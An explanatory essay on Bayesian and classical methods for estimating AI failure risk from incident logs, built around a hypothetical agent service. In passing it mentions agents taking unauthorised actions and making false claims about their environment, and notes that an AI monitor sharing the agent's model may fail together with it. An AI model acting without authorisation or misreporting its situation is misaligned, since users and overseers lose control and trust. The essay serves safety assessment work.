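# Estimating AI Risk from a History of Failures

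## What it means for a risk estimate to depend on past failures

Risk estimation means judging how likely something is to go wrong and how severe it would be. In AI, it usually starts from little evidence. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) name the lack of historical data as one cause of uncertainty about advanced systems. They want risk models to change as evaluations, incidents and red-teaming results (from deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) come in. An analyst can use a history of failures to set a fixed estimate, or can update the estimate after each new failure and each stretch of work without one.

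Methods for updating a risk estimate come from several fields. Statisticians worked out how to revise a belief about an unknown rate, reliability engineers worked out how to account for repairs, and nuclear analysts have had to decide how much one meltdown should change the estimated risk of another. Researchers are now applying this work to AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by running code or sending messages. No single theory covers all of these methods, and although "adaptive risk estimation with memory" describes them fairly well, it is not the name of an established discipline.

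### An agent service in its eleventh month

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent service. Customers have sent it 100,000 tasks a month for ten months. The company counts any action that the customer did not authorise as a failure, and it has seen three failures, at 7.5, 8.3 and 8.6 months after launch. How likely is a failure in month 11?

The quickest answer divides three failures by a million tasks. Multiply that rate by the 100,000 tasks of month 11 and the expected number of failures is 0.3. This is not yet a probability, because some months would bring two failures and many would bring none. If failures arrive independently and at a steady rate, the conversion is

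probability of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

where exposure is the number of tasks and exp is the exponential function. For month 11 that gives 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%.

The conversion makes a noticeable difference only when the expected number of failures is large. Over the next twelve months, the same rate implies 3.6 expected failures, which is a 97% chance of at least one, not a 360% chance. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013), in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, cite a French newspaper that, two weeks after the Fukushima accident, put the chance of a major nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years at more than 100%. Figures like that result from multiplying a rate by an exposure without converting the product to a probability.

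So 26% is a properly calculated answer. It also ignores most of what the company knows. Nothing went wrong in the first 750,000 tasks, and then all three failures fell within about five weeks. At a steady rate, three failures in ten months would bunch that tightly only about 3% of the time (though anyone who spots a pattern first and works out the odds afterwards should not lean hard on the result). An analyst who trusts only recent evidence gets quite different answers from the same log:

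| Part of the record used | Failures | Tasks | Expected failures in month 11 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten months | 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Last five months | 3 | 500,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Last three months | 3 | 300,000 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Last month | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |

The estimate in the last row is not credible, since one month without failures cannot show that a service never fails. But the long average in the first row is also flawed, because it lags behind any change. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents, found that accidents per operating facility fell over at least 30 years, and that a running average therefore overstated the recent rate. If the agent service is getting worse, its ten-month average understates its current failure rate.

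A risk estimate can depend more on how heavily it weights the recent past than on the events themselves. In their 2012 working paper *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a moving average that gives recent years more weight. They concluded that Fukushima had raised the risk of a core meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. In a plain average, one more accident can at most double the estimate if there has already been at least one. They defended their method by arguing that the usual methods assume independent events, and that nuclear accidents violate this assumption.

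The log also leaves out what the company did about the failures. If its engineers traced the failure at 8.6 months to a badly written permission check and replaced the check the same day, most of the million tasks ran on an earlier version of the service. The directly relevant record is then the 140,000 tasks since the fix, which had no failures. The log also omits what failure rate anyone expected at launch. An operator whose earlier services failed about once per million tasks would attribute some of the three failures to bad luck and estimate a rate between one and three per million, while an operator used to ten per million would estimate a rate somewhere above three.

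### Failures, incidents and exposure

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "failure", "error" and "fault" mean different things in different standards, and adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary. In that vocabulary, an error is a human mistake or a wrong state of the system, a fault is the form an error takes in the software, and a failure occurs when the system stops performing a required function or performs it outside its limits. A fault can remain in the software for months before a task triggers it.

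For counting, it is more useful to define a failure more broadly, as an event of a kind that somebody has defined in advance as unwanted, whether or not it did harm. An operator who decides afterwards what to count can get almost any count. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want the definition to include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as well as wrong answers. They would count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the task to a person. Two companies with identical agents could report different failure rates because only one of them logs those handovers as failures.

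An incident is a failure that somebody noticed and recorded, so a log of incidents will usually omit some failures. Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure, measured in whatever unit suits the system, such as tasks, hours or miles. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure.

Leaving out exposure can reverse a comparison. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 "disengagements", occasions when a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from tests by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The four companies rank in a different order by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Many AI incident reports don't include an equivalent of mileage.

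### When history is irrelevant

Suppose the company knew that its service fails three times per million tasks, and always will. The chance of a failure in month 11 would then be 26% whether it followed ten perfect months or a month with five failures. The standard model of this situation is the Poisson process, in which failures arrive independently of one another at a known rate, so past failures do not change the chance of future ones. Likewise, a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

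No operator knows the true failure rate. The rate may well be constant, but the company has to learn it from the record, so each failure and each month without one changes what the company should believe. Statisticians describe this belief as a probability distribution over the possible rates, called the prior before the observations are taken into account and the posterior afterward. If the rate is constant, past failures change the estimate but not the service's chance of failing on the next task. The dates of the failures don't affect the estimate, so three failures in a million tasks mean the same thing whether they came in the first week or the last.

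The dates of past failures matter when the failure rate can change. The quantity to estimate is then the intensity, which is the failure rate at a given moment, given everything that has happened up to then. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding projects of equal quality. One has run without incident, while in the other the agent has just made an invalid tool call or a false claim about its working environment. If the false claim is still in the text the agent works from, the second project may well have the higher intensity, even though inspecting the code would show no difference.

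### The appeal of a fixed rate

Analysts still assume a constant rate mainly because it is simple. *Exponential*, a page in the product reliability handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, describes the constant-rate model as the simplest lifetime model, with a single unknown number to estimate. The model also makes planning easy. According to the US National Academies, it comes with straightforward methods for setting confidence bounds and deciding how long a test must run, and the Defense Department's reliability primer and numerous textbooks treat it as the nominal case.

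There is also a physical argument for assuming a constant rate. Many products fail often when new and again when they wear out, with a long period between when the failure rate is steady, and NIST considers the constant rate an excellent model for that period. When the rate changes, NIST suggests splitting time into weeks or months and giving each its own constant rate. For the agent service, that would mean seven months with no failures, one month with one, one month with two, and then none again, which is too little data per month to estimate a rate. With three failures in total, an analyst may assume a fixed rate simply because the record cannot support a more complex model.

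It is still unclear whether a constant failure rate suits AI agents, and the debate has already changed direction twice. The debate is about failures within a single task rather than over the life of a service, but the difficulty is the same. METR, a research organisation, had tested agents on 170 tasks and recorded how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent in the data, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise,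 to make the constant rate the default.

In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that has one more parameter, which lets the chance of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. The chance fell for every model tested and for humans. Within two weeks, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He also pointed out that Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed 99% of the time. That difference matters more for safety than the direction of the trend.

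*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that METR's success curves could not have settled the matter. An agent might face two equally common kinds of task, with a constant failure rate on each, but a half-life of 10 minutes on one and 100 minutes on the other. Its average success rate would drop by 22% between tasks of 10 and 20 minutes, but by only 7% between tasks of 100 and 110 minutes, because nearly all the successes at those lengths are on the easier kind. The agent would therefore seem to grow more reliable as it works, even though it does not. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and demographers have known about the effect since the 1970s.

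Running the same task several times helps because it holds the task's difficulty fixed. When Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs, no model showed clear signs of a falling failure rate, and five leading models in METR's older data showed signs of a rising one. In the newer data, the signs of a rise disappear if the analysis includes only tasks with directly measured human times. All of these results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with these data. I would put more weight on the negative finding that a falling curve doesn't prove that any agent's failure rate falls.

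Records that run over months, like the company's, can at least be checked for a trend. In the California data, Pan and colleagues found that disengagements per mile fell over the two years for Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly, but its monthly counts varied about twice as widely as expected from a Poisson process, and once the analysis accounted for that, the improvement was indistinguishable from chance. Assuming a fixed rate would therefore have been tolerable for only some of these fleets.

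### Three ways a past failure bears on present risk

A failure can reveal a failure rate that has been the same all along. The agent service may have had the same fault since launch, with the first task to trigger it arriving at 7.5 months. In that case, the company should raise its estimate because the service was always worse than seven months without a failure had suggested.

A failure can also cause further failures. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file. The edit produces misleading output, which spoils the agent's next diagnosis. In such cases the failure raises the risk itself, so the estimate should also rise, at least for a while. Hawkes processes are the usual model for this. Yan and colleagues studied 78 recorded coding sessions containing 52 incidents and found that a model with a memory of earlier incidents predicted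 later ones better than a matched model without it. They call the analysis exploratory, and the incident labels are provisional. Better prediction also would not prove that one incident caused another, because a session with one error may simply be a hard session, with a higher failure rate from the start.

Finally, a failure can prompt a repair, which is the only way a failure can lower the risk estimate. For an AI system, Pan and colleagues count retraining, a revised policy or a tighter limit on the agent's permissions as repairs, much as an engineer would count a replaced part. A repair may not lower the estimate, because it can miss the cause or introduce a new fault.

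All three can affect the same log. Since the failure at 8.6 months, the agent service has completed 140,000 tasks without another, and the company would like to credit its new permission check. But at a rate of three failures per million tasks, a run that long without a failure would happen by chance two times in three. Even at ten per million, the rate of the last three months, it would happen about one time in four.

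## Updating an unknown but constant failure rate

Those odds all start from a rate that somebody supplied, three per million or ten per million. When nobody knows the rate, Bayesian updating turns the prior into the posterior by giving more weight to the rates that fit the record:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the likelihood is the probability of the observed record given a particular failure rate. The simplest version assumes a constant rate, but most of the same algebra applies to models with a changing rate.

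### The two standard updates

Suppose that every task fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The likelihood of s failures in n tasks is then proportional to

p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

For the prior, statisticians usually pick a beta distribution, because its density has the same form: it is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), where the analyst chooses α and β. Multiplying prior by likelihood just adds the exponents:

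p^(α + s − 1) × (1 − p)^(β + n − s − 1)

This is another beta distribution. The whole update consists of adding the failures to α and the successes to β. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so the estimated chance that the next task fails is

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

In effect, the analyst invents an earlier record of α failures and β successes and pools it with the real one. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model.

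Exposure does not always come in separate trials. An agent that watches a network around the clock has a failure rate per hour, which we can write as λ. If failures follow a Poisson process, the likelihood of x failures in an exposure t is proportional to λ^x × exp(−λt). The matching prior is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ). Multiplying again adds the exponents, and the posterior is a gamma distribution with a + x in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its mean is

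(a + x) / (b + t)

Statisticians call a the shape and b the rate. The second name is unlucky here, since b is an amount of exposure and not a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive this gamma-Poisson update and take it one step further. Averaging the chance of a clean run over the whole posterior gives the probability that a further exposure u will bring no failure:

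((b + t) / (b + t + u))^(a + x)

The agent service handles separate tasks, so the beta-binomial model is strictly the correct one, but with failures this rare, using a Poisson model instead makes no practical difference. Butler and Finelli (1993) use the same approximation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where they replace 1 − (1 − p)^n with 1 − exp(−np). The two are almost exactly equal when p is small and n is large.

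### The agent service, month by month

Suppose the company starts with a gamma prior of shape 1 and rate 1, with exposure counted in millions of tasks. It expects one failure per million tasks, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it had seen one failure in a million tasks. The prior is loose enough to leave a 5% chance that the true rate is above three per million.

| Point in time | Failures so far | Tasks so far (millions) | Estimated failures per million tasks |
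|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 = 1.00 |
| End of month 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 / 1.7 = 0.59 |
| End of month 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 / 1.8 = 1.1 |
| End of month 9 | 3 | 0.9 | 4 / 1.9 = 2.1 |
| End of month 10 | 3 | 1.0 | 4 / 2.0 = 2.0 |

The estimated failure rate falls by two fifths over seven months without a failure, then more than triples after the failures in the next two months. The chance of at least one failure in month 11 is 1 − (2.0 / 2.1)^4, or 18%. This is lower than the 26% calculated from the raw rate of three failures per million tasks because the prior lowers the estimate. The posterior is still wide, with 95% of its probability between about 0.5 and 4.4 failures per million tasks.

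If the failure rate is constant, the dates of the failures don't affect the final estimate, because the likelihood λ^x × exp(−λt) depends only on the number of failures, x, and the total exposure, t. If all three failures had come in the first week, the estimate would have risen to 3.9 and then fallen to the same 2.0. An analyst who wants the dates to count needs a different model, such as one that gives older evidence less weight.

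### Laplace's rule of succession

An analyst who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely at the outset is using a beta prior with α = β = 1. The estimate then becomes

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to work out the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He got odds of about 1.8 million to one in favour, based on 5,000 years of daily sunrises. He added that anyone who understood what produces the days and seasons would be far more confident.

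Engineers still use the rule. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety case for BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one worked example, three sensors face the same 1,000 hazardous encounters and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The rule gives failure probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in a thousand. The raw frequency for the first sensor would be zero, so any later calculation using that figure would treat the sensor as perfect.

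The rule's prior is too pessimistic. Before the first task, it puts the chance of failure at one half, and gives only a 0.1% chance that the service fails less than once per thousand tasks. No company would launch a service that it expected to fail half the time. After ten tasks without a failure, the estimate is still 1 in 12. A million tasks outweigh most of the prior's effect, but the rule still estimates four failures per million for the agent service, twice the gamma estimate.

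The answer also depends on how the analyst sorts the failures. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the rule gives a risk of about 0.1% per task if the analyst counts all failures together. If the analyst keeps separate counts for 20 kinds of failure, applies the rule to each and adds the results, the same record gives about 2%.

These faults make the rule overestimate risk, but it can also underestimate risk because it assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Software buyers often hear that a product is trustworthy because its developers' method has always worked before. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to this claim and find that ten successes in ten projects would still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not succeed. They think even this is probably optimistic, since no two software projects are similar enough to fit the rule's assumption and nobody has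 a good measure of how similar they are.

### When nothing has failed yet

A record with no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each task fails with probability p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. Find the p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability of 95% or more. The approximation is good even for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms among 20 components in a control condition. The exact 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is 13.9%, against 15% from the rule of three. The paper warns that this limit does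 not carry over to kinds of component outside the test.

After seven months without a failure, the upper limit on the agent service's failure rate was 4.3 per million tasks. This did not rule out the rate of three per million later estimated from the full ten-month log. A service with that rate has about a 12% chance of completing its first 700,000 tasks without a failure, so zero observed failures does not mean zero risk.

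"95% confidence" has two meanings here, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In the classical sense, it means a system with a failure rate above the stated limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. In the Bayesian sense, it means the failure rate is below the limit with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. The two are easy to confuse because they give nearly the same number with a uniform prior.

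The Jeffreys prior is a popular alternative to the uniform prior. A prior that is uniform over failure rates is not uniform over the average time between failures, so a uniform prior gives different results depending on which of the two the analyst uses. The Jeffreys prior gives consistent results with either one. For a probability, it is a beta distribution with α = β = ½, so the analyst in effect adds half a failure to the record instead of a whole one. After n clean tasks, the 95% limit is about 1.9/n instead of 3/n. For the agent service at the end of month 7, the limit is 2.7 per million instead of 4.3.

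The choice of prior can greatly change how much testing is needed. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. With the Jeffreys prior, the same claim takes about 176 million miles. The two priors differ by about 100 million miles of driving, though both are meant to represent knowing nothing in advance.

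Giving the prior no weight works well only once there are some failures to count. Littlewood and Strigini try this by letting a and b shrink to zero, so that the data alone determine the posterior. If there have been no failures, the posterior is no longer a proper probability distribution and cannot be used to predict anything.

A clean record is less reassuring when the failures being tested for are rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers at some rate or at half that rate, after a clean run of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests). If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower one to about a fourteenth of what they were. If it is 1 in 1,000, the run only multiplies those odds by 0.77, and for even rarer harms it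 barely changes them.

Kaur also concludes that for harms more common than about 1.3 in 1,000, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At a rate of 1 in 100, however, one hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers and the other about two and a half, so a single one is also evidence for the safer hypothesis, as Kaur acknowledges. Only in the narrow range between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000 does a single harmful answer count against the model, but less strongly than a clean run counts in its favor.

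### How far the first failure moves the estimate

In the gamma-Poisson model, the first failure raises the estimated failure rate from a / (b + t) to (a + 1) / (b + t). This multiplies the estimate by 1 + 1/a, a factor that depends only on the prior's shape parameter, a, and not on how long the system ran without failure.

Three analysts might read the agent service's log. One uses the Jeffreys prior, which for a failure rate has shape ½ and rate 0. Another uses the company's prior, with shape 1 and rate 1. A third has run similar services and seen ten failures in ten million tasks, so uses shape 10 and rate 10. The second and third analysts both start with an estimate of one failure per million tasks.

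| Prior | Just before the first failure | Just after it | After month 10 | Chance of a failure in month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys (½, 0) | 0.67 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 28% |
| Company (1, 1) | 0.57 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 18% |
| Experienced operator (10, 10) | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 11% |

The middle columns give failures per million tasks. The first failure triples one estimate, doubles another and raises the last by a tenth. None of the three operators has made a mistake. The experienced operator is right to change the estimate so little if the new service really is like the old ones, but badly wrong if it isn't, and three failures are too few to show whether it is. With a hundred times the record, 300 failures in 100 million tasks, the three estimates would nearly agree, at 3.0, 3.0 and 2.8.

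Zhao and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from few or no failures are "seriously sensitive" to the prior, and that a mathematically convenient prior often contains assumptions that nobody can justify. They instead use the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. A simpler precaution is to publish the estimate under several priors, as in the table. If a decision depends on which of these priors is used, the log does not contain enough evidence to support it.

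### Failure rates too low for testing to demonstrate

For some systems, even one failure per million tasks is far too many. The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

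Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test such a claim. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means about ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it fails once would take 1.14 million years on average. Ten copies would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. These figures are optimistic, because a single failure is far too little data for a good estimate.

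Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from the posterior. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for time t without failure has a t / (t + u) chance of running for a further time u without failure, which is one half when u equals t. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000, and a tester would need to observe a billion hours without failure to give the same odds for the next billion.

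A strong prior can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Suppose the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would let an assessor conclude from 1,000 hours without failure that the system met this requirement. In the example most favourable to testing, the assessor had to start out believing that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised that to 50%.

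Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure probability as testers removed its bugs. Even if the trend held, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

An AI service can collect exposure much faster than an aircraft. By the rule of three, showing that failures are rarer than one in 100 million tasks takes 300 million tasks without a failure. The hypothetical company would need 250 years to complete that many, but a provider handling ten million tasks a day would need a month. The provider would have to leave the system unchanged for the whole month and notice every failure, and its users would bear the risk in the meantime. Testing before release provides less exposure. Kaur calculates that if an evaluation is limited to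 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of the higher harm rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. If red-teamers can draw out harmful behaviour from an unsafe model nine times in ten, but from a safe one only one time in ten, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Those rates are illustrative, and someone would have to establish the rates for a real procedure.

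Werling and colleagues try to avoid the problem by testing parts instead of the whole car. In their example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors' failure probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 in a thousand, the system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. They needed only 1,000 encounters, whereas testing the complete system would have taken about 100,000 clean stops.

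The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli dispute for software. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as proving that the whole system is safe. A camera, a lidar and a radar work on different physical principles, so they are more likely to fail independently than programs written to one specification. An AI monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches is much less likely to fail independently of that agent.

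Regulators have known about this difficulty for decades and have mostly worked around it. The civil avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could verify one with enough confidence. It calls for good development practice instead, which they consider far short of the assurance needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, even though another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Britain's nuclear guidelines did not allow safety analysts to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, its designers had to add a separate safety mechanism.

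## Drawing conclusions from partial prior beliefs

When testing alone can't support a safety claim, most of the confidence has to come from the prior, and few assessors can defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates. An assessor who knows how similar systems turned out can more easily defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this one fails less than once in 10,000 runs." Many priors are consistent with that statement. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers all of them and claims only the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test. The method dates from 2011, and its early users applied it to systems such as nuclear protection software.

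### The least favourable prior

Suppose a system fails on each run with an unknown probability x, independently of the other runs. Before the test, the assessor assigns probability t to x being at most e. The system then completes n runs without a failure, and the assessor wants to claim that x is at most p, where p is greater than e.

A system with failure probability x completes n clean runs with probability (1 − x)^n, which falls as x rises. The assessor's confidence in the claim will be lowest if the prior makes the clean record as unlikely as possible when the claim is true, and as likely as possible when it is false. The weight t must lie somewhere between 0 and e, and a clean record is least likely at e itself. The remaining weight, 1 − t, does the most harm just above p, where the claim is false but only barely. No other arrangement gives a lower result, so the assessor can claim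 a confidence of at least

t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

If e = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, a system with failure probability e has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and a system with failure probability p has a 37% chance. After such a record, an assessor who was 90% sure beforehand can claim 96% confidence, while one who was 50% sure can claim only 71%.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed. A test of n clean runs multiplies the prior odds, t / (1 − t), by about exp((p − e)n). To reach 95% confidence, the assessor who starts at 90% needs about 830 clean runs, and the one who starts at 50% needs about 3,270. The rule of three requires 3,000, so the conservative method requires fewer runs for any assessor who starts more than about 56% sure.

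No number of clean runs can support a limit stricter than e, because the assessor has not said how the weight t is spread over values up to e, and all of it may sit at e. A limit p only slightly looser than e can be supported, but this takes many clean runs because the odds improve slowly when the gap p − e is small.

The opening statement can take other forms. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists confidence that the system is perfect, with a failure probability of exactly zero, and a minimum expected chance of passing a given number of tests. The least favourable prior depends on the form of the statement and on the question the posterior is used to answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that reusing the least favourable prior for one question to answer another produces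 optimistic errors. For example, suppose the assessor who is 90% sure wants the expected failure probability after only ten clean runs. The prior that puts the remaining 10% just above p gives about 0.0002. A prior that puts that 10% near 0.1 fits the assessor's belief equally well but gives about 0.004.

### When the system fails once

A single failure can reduce this confidence to zero. The probability of one failure in n runs is proportional to x(1 − x)^(n − 1), which is close to zero when x is close to zero. The assessor's belief allows the whole weight t to sit near x = 0. Under that prior, a good system would almost never have produced the failure, so it must have come from a bad one.

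Zhao and colleagues prevent this by adding a second belief, that the failure probability cannot fall below some floor. For a driverless car they assume a floor of one fatal accident per 10^15 miles, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. The weight t then sits at either the floor or e, whichever makes the record less likely. The doubt sits just above p, or at the observed failure frequency if that is higher.

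The agent service example shows how much the conclusion depends on the floor. Suppose the company was 90% sure at launch that its service would fail at most once per million tasks, and it wants to claim fewer than three failures per million. If the first failure comes after 750,000 tasks without one, the company's confidence in the claim is at least 97.6% just before that failure.

| Lowest failure rate the company considers possible | Confidence just after the first failure |
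|---|---|
| One per 100 million tasks | 22% |
| One per billion tasks | 3% |
| No floor | 0% |

With the gamma prior of shape 1 and rate 1, the company's confidence in the same claim would have fallen only from 99.5% to 96.7%. That prior's smooth curve puts a lot of weight on rates around one per million, where a first failure at 7.5 months would not be surprising. The company would have to explain why it believes that whole curve, not just the 90%.

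### Required mileage for driverless cars

In 2016, the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This is a classical statistical result that uses no prior. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles an assessor with a partial prior belief would need to reach the same target. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

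The advantage reverses when there have been fatalities. In the table, the assessor using the conservative method is again 90% sure that the hundredfold target is met, and all claims are at 95% confidence.

| Claimed limit on fatal accidents per 100 million miles | Fatal accidents seen | Classical method | Uniform prior | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 275 million miles | 275 million | 69 million |
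| 0.41 | 1 | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 0.87 | 43 | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical figures in the last two rows give the distance at which a fleet with the stated rate could show that it is safer than human drivers. Showing that its rate is below the stated limit is harder. One death in 243 million miles is a rate of 0.41 per 100 million, so that record cannot give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. Compared with the uniform prior, which is a fairer baseline, the conservative method still requires three times as many miles after one death and twelve times as many after 43.

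Most of this extra distance comes from the floor. As long as the least favourable prior has its weight at the floor and just above p, each death adds about ln(p / floor) / p miles to the requirement, which is 1.8 billion miles for the last row. If the assessor could defend a floor a thousand times higher, one fatal accident per 10^12 miles, the total would fall from 79 billion miles to 45 billion, even though neither floor has any practical meaning for the cars on the road.

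Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that has met its target, then has one fatality, finds no design fault and asks to continue testing. By their formula, a company that had reached 95% confidence after 69 million fatality-free miles would need about another 1.5 billion miles to regain that confidence. They think requiring the extra miles is in the public interest because the method leaves no room for unnoticed optimistic assumptions.

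### Extending deployment in stages

Even 69 million miles is more than most developers can drive before they sell a car. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting circle, in which uncertainty about safety makes large-scale deployment hard to justify, but only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, try to break the circle by claiming less. They ask how much further the fleet can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a level the decision maker has accepted, rather than whether the failure rate is below some tiny limit. They call this amount of further operation the confidence horizon.

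In the simplest version, the assessor states a confidence P that the system has no dangerous design fault and therefore has a failure probability of zero. If the rest of the prior is as unfavourable as possible, the chance of further safe operation depends only on P and the ratio of future to past operation.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 95% confidence of no mishap |
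|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

An assessor who looks only a short way ahead can therefore start with modest confidence and look further ahead as the clean record grows. For a very long horizon, the clean record adds almost nothing, so the assessor must have been 95% sure from the start.

A growing fleet has a shorter horizon in calendar time. With P at 92%, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months has a horizon of ten more, by which point its total operation is six times the past amount. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times the past amount after √6 ≈ 2.45 times the period already completed. That leaves a horizon of 1.45 times that period. Bishop and colleagues work through the example of an industrial fleet that starts with five vehicles on trial for 24 months and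 then adds ten a month. Its horizon drops to ten months when production begins. Adding only three a month for the first year of production keeps the horizon above 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues' method works best for simple vehicles in closed environments, such as a heavy truck in a mine, where somebody might reasonably believe that the vehicle is perfect. Nobody could reasonably believe that of a consumer car that relies on machine learning. For the first few test vehicles, they instead assume 80% confidence that accidents happen less than once per 100 million kilometres. Over the short distances these vehicles drive, a rate that low is almost as good as perfection. If the decision maker accepts a 10% chance of a mishap, one month of safe driving by one vehicle is enough to justify running three vehicles the next month. After three months, with nine vehicles on the road and 13 vehicle-months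 completed, those nine could run for another 4.3 months at the same accepted risk.

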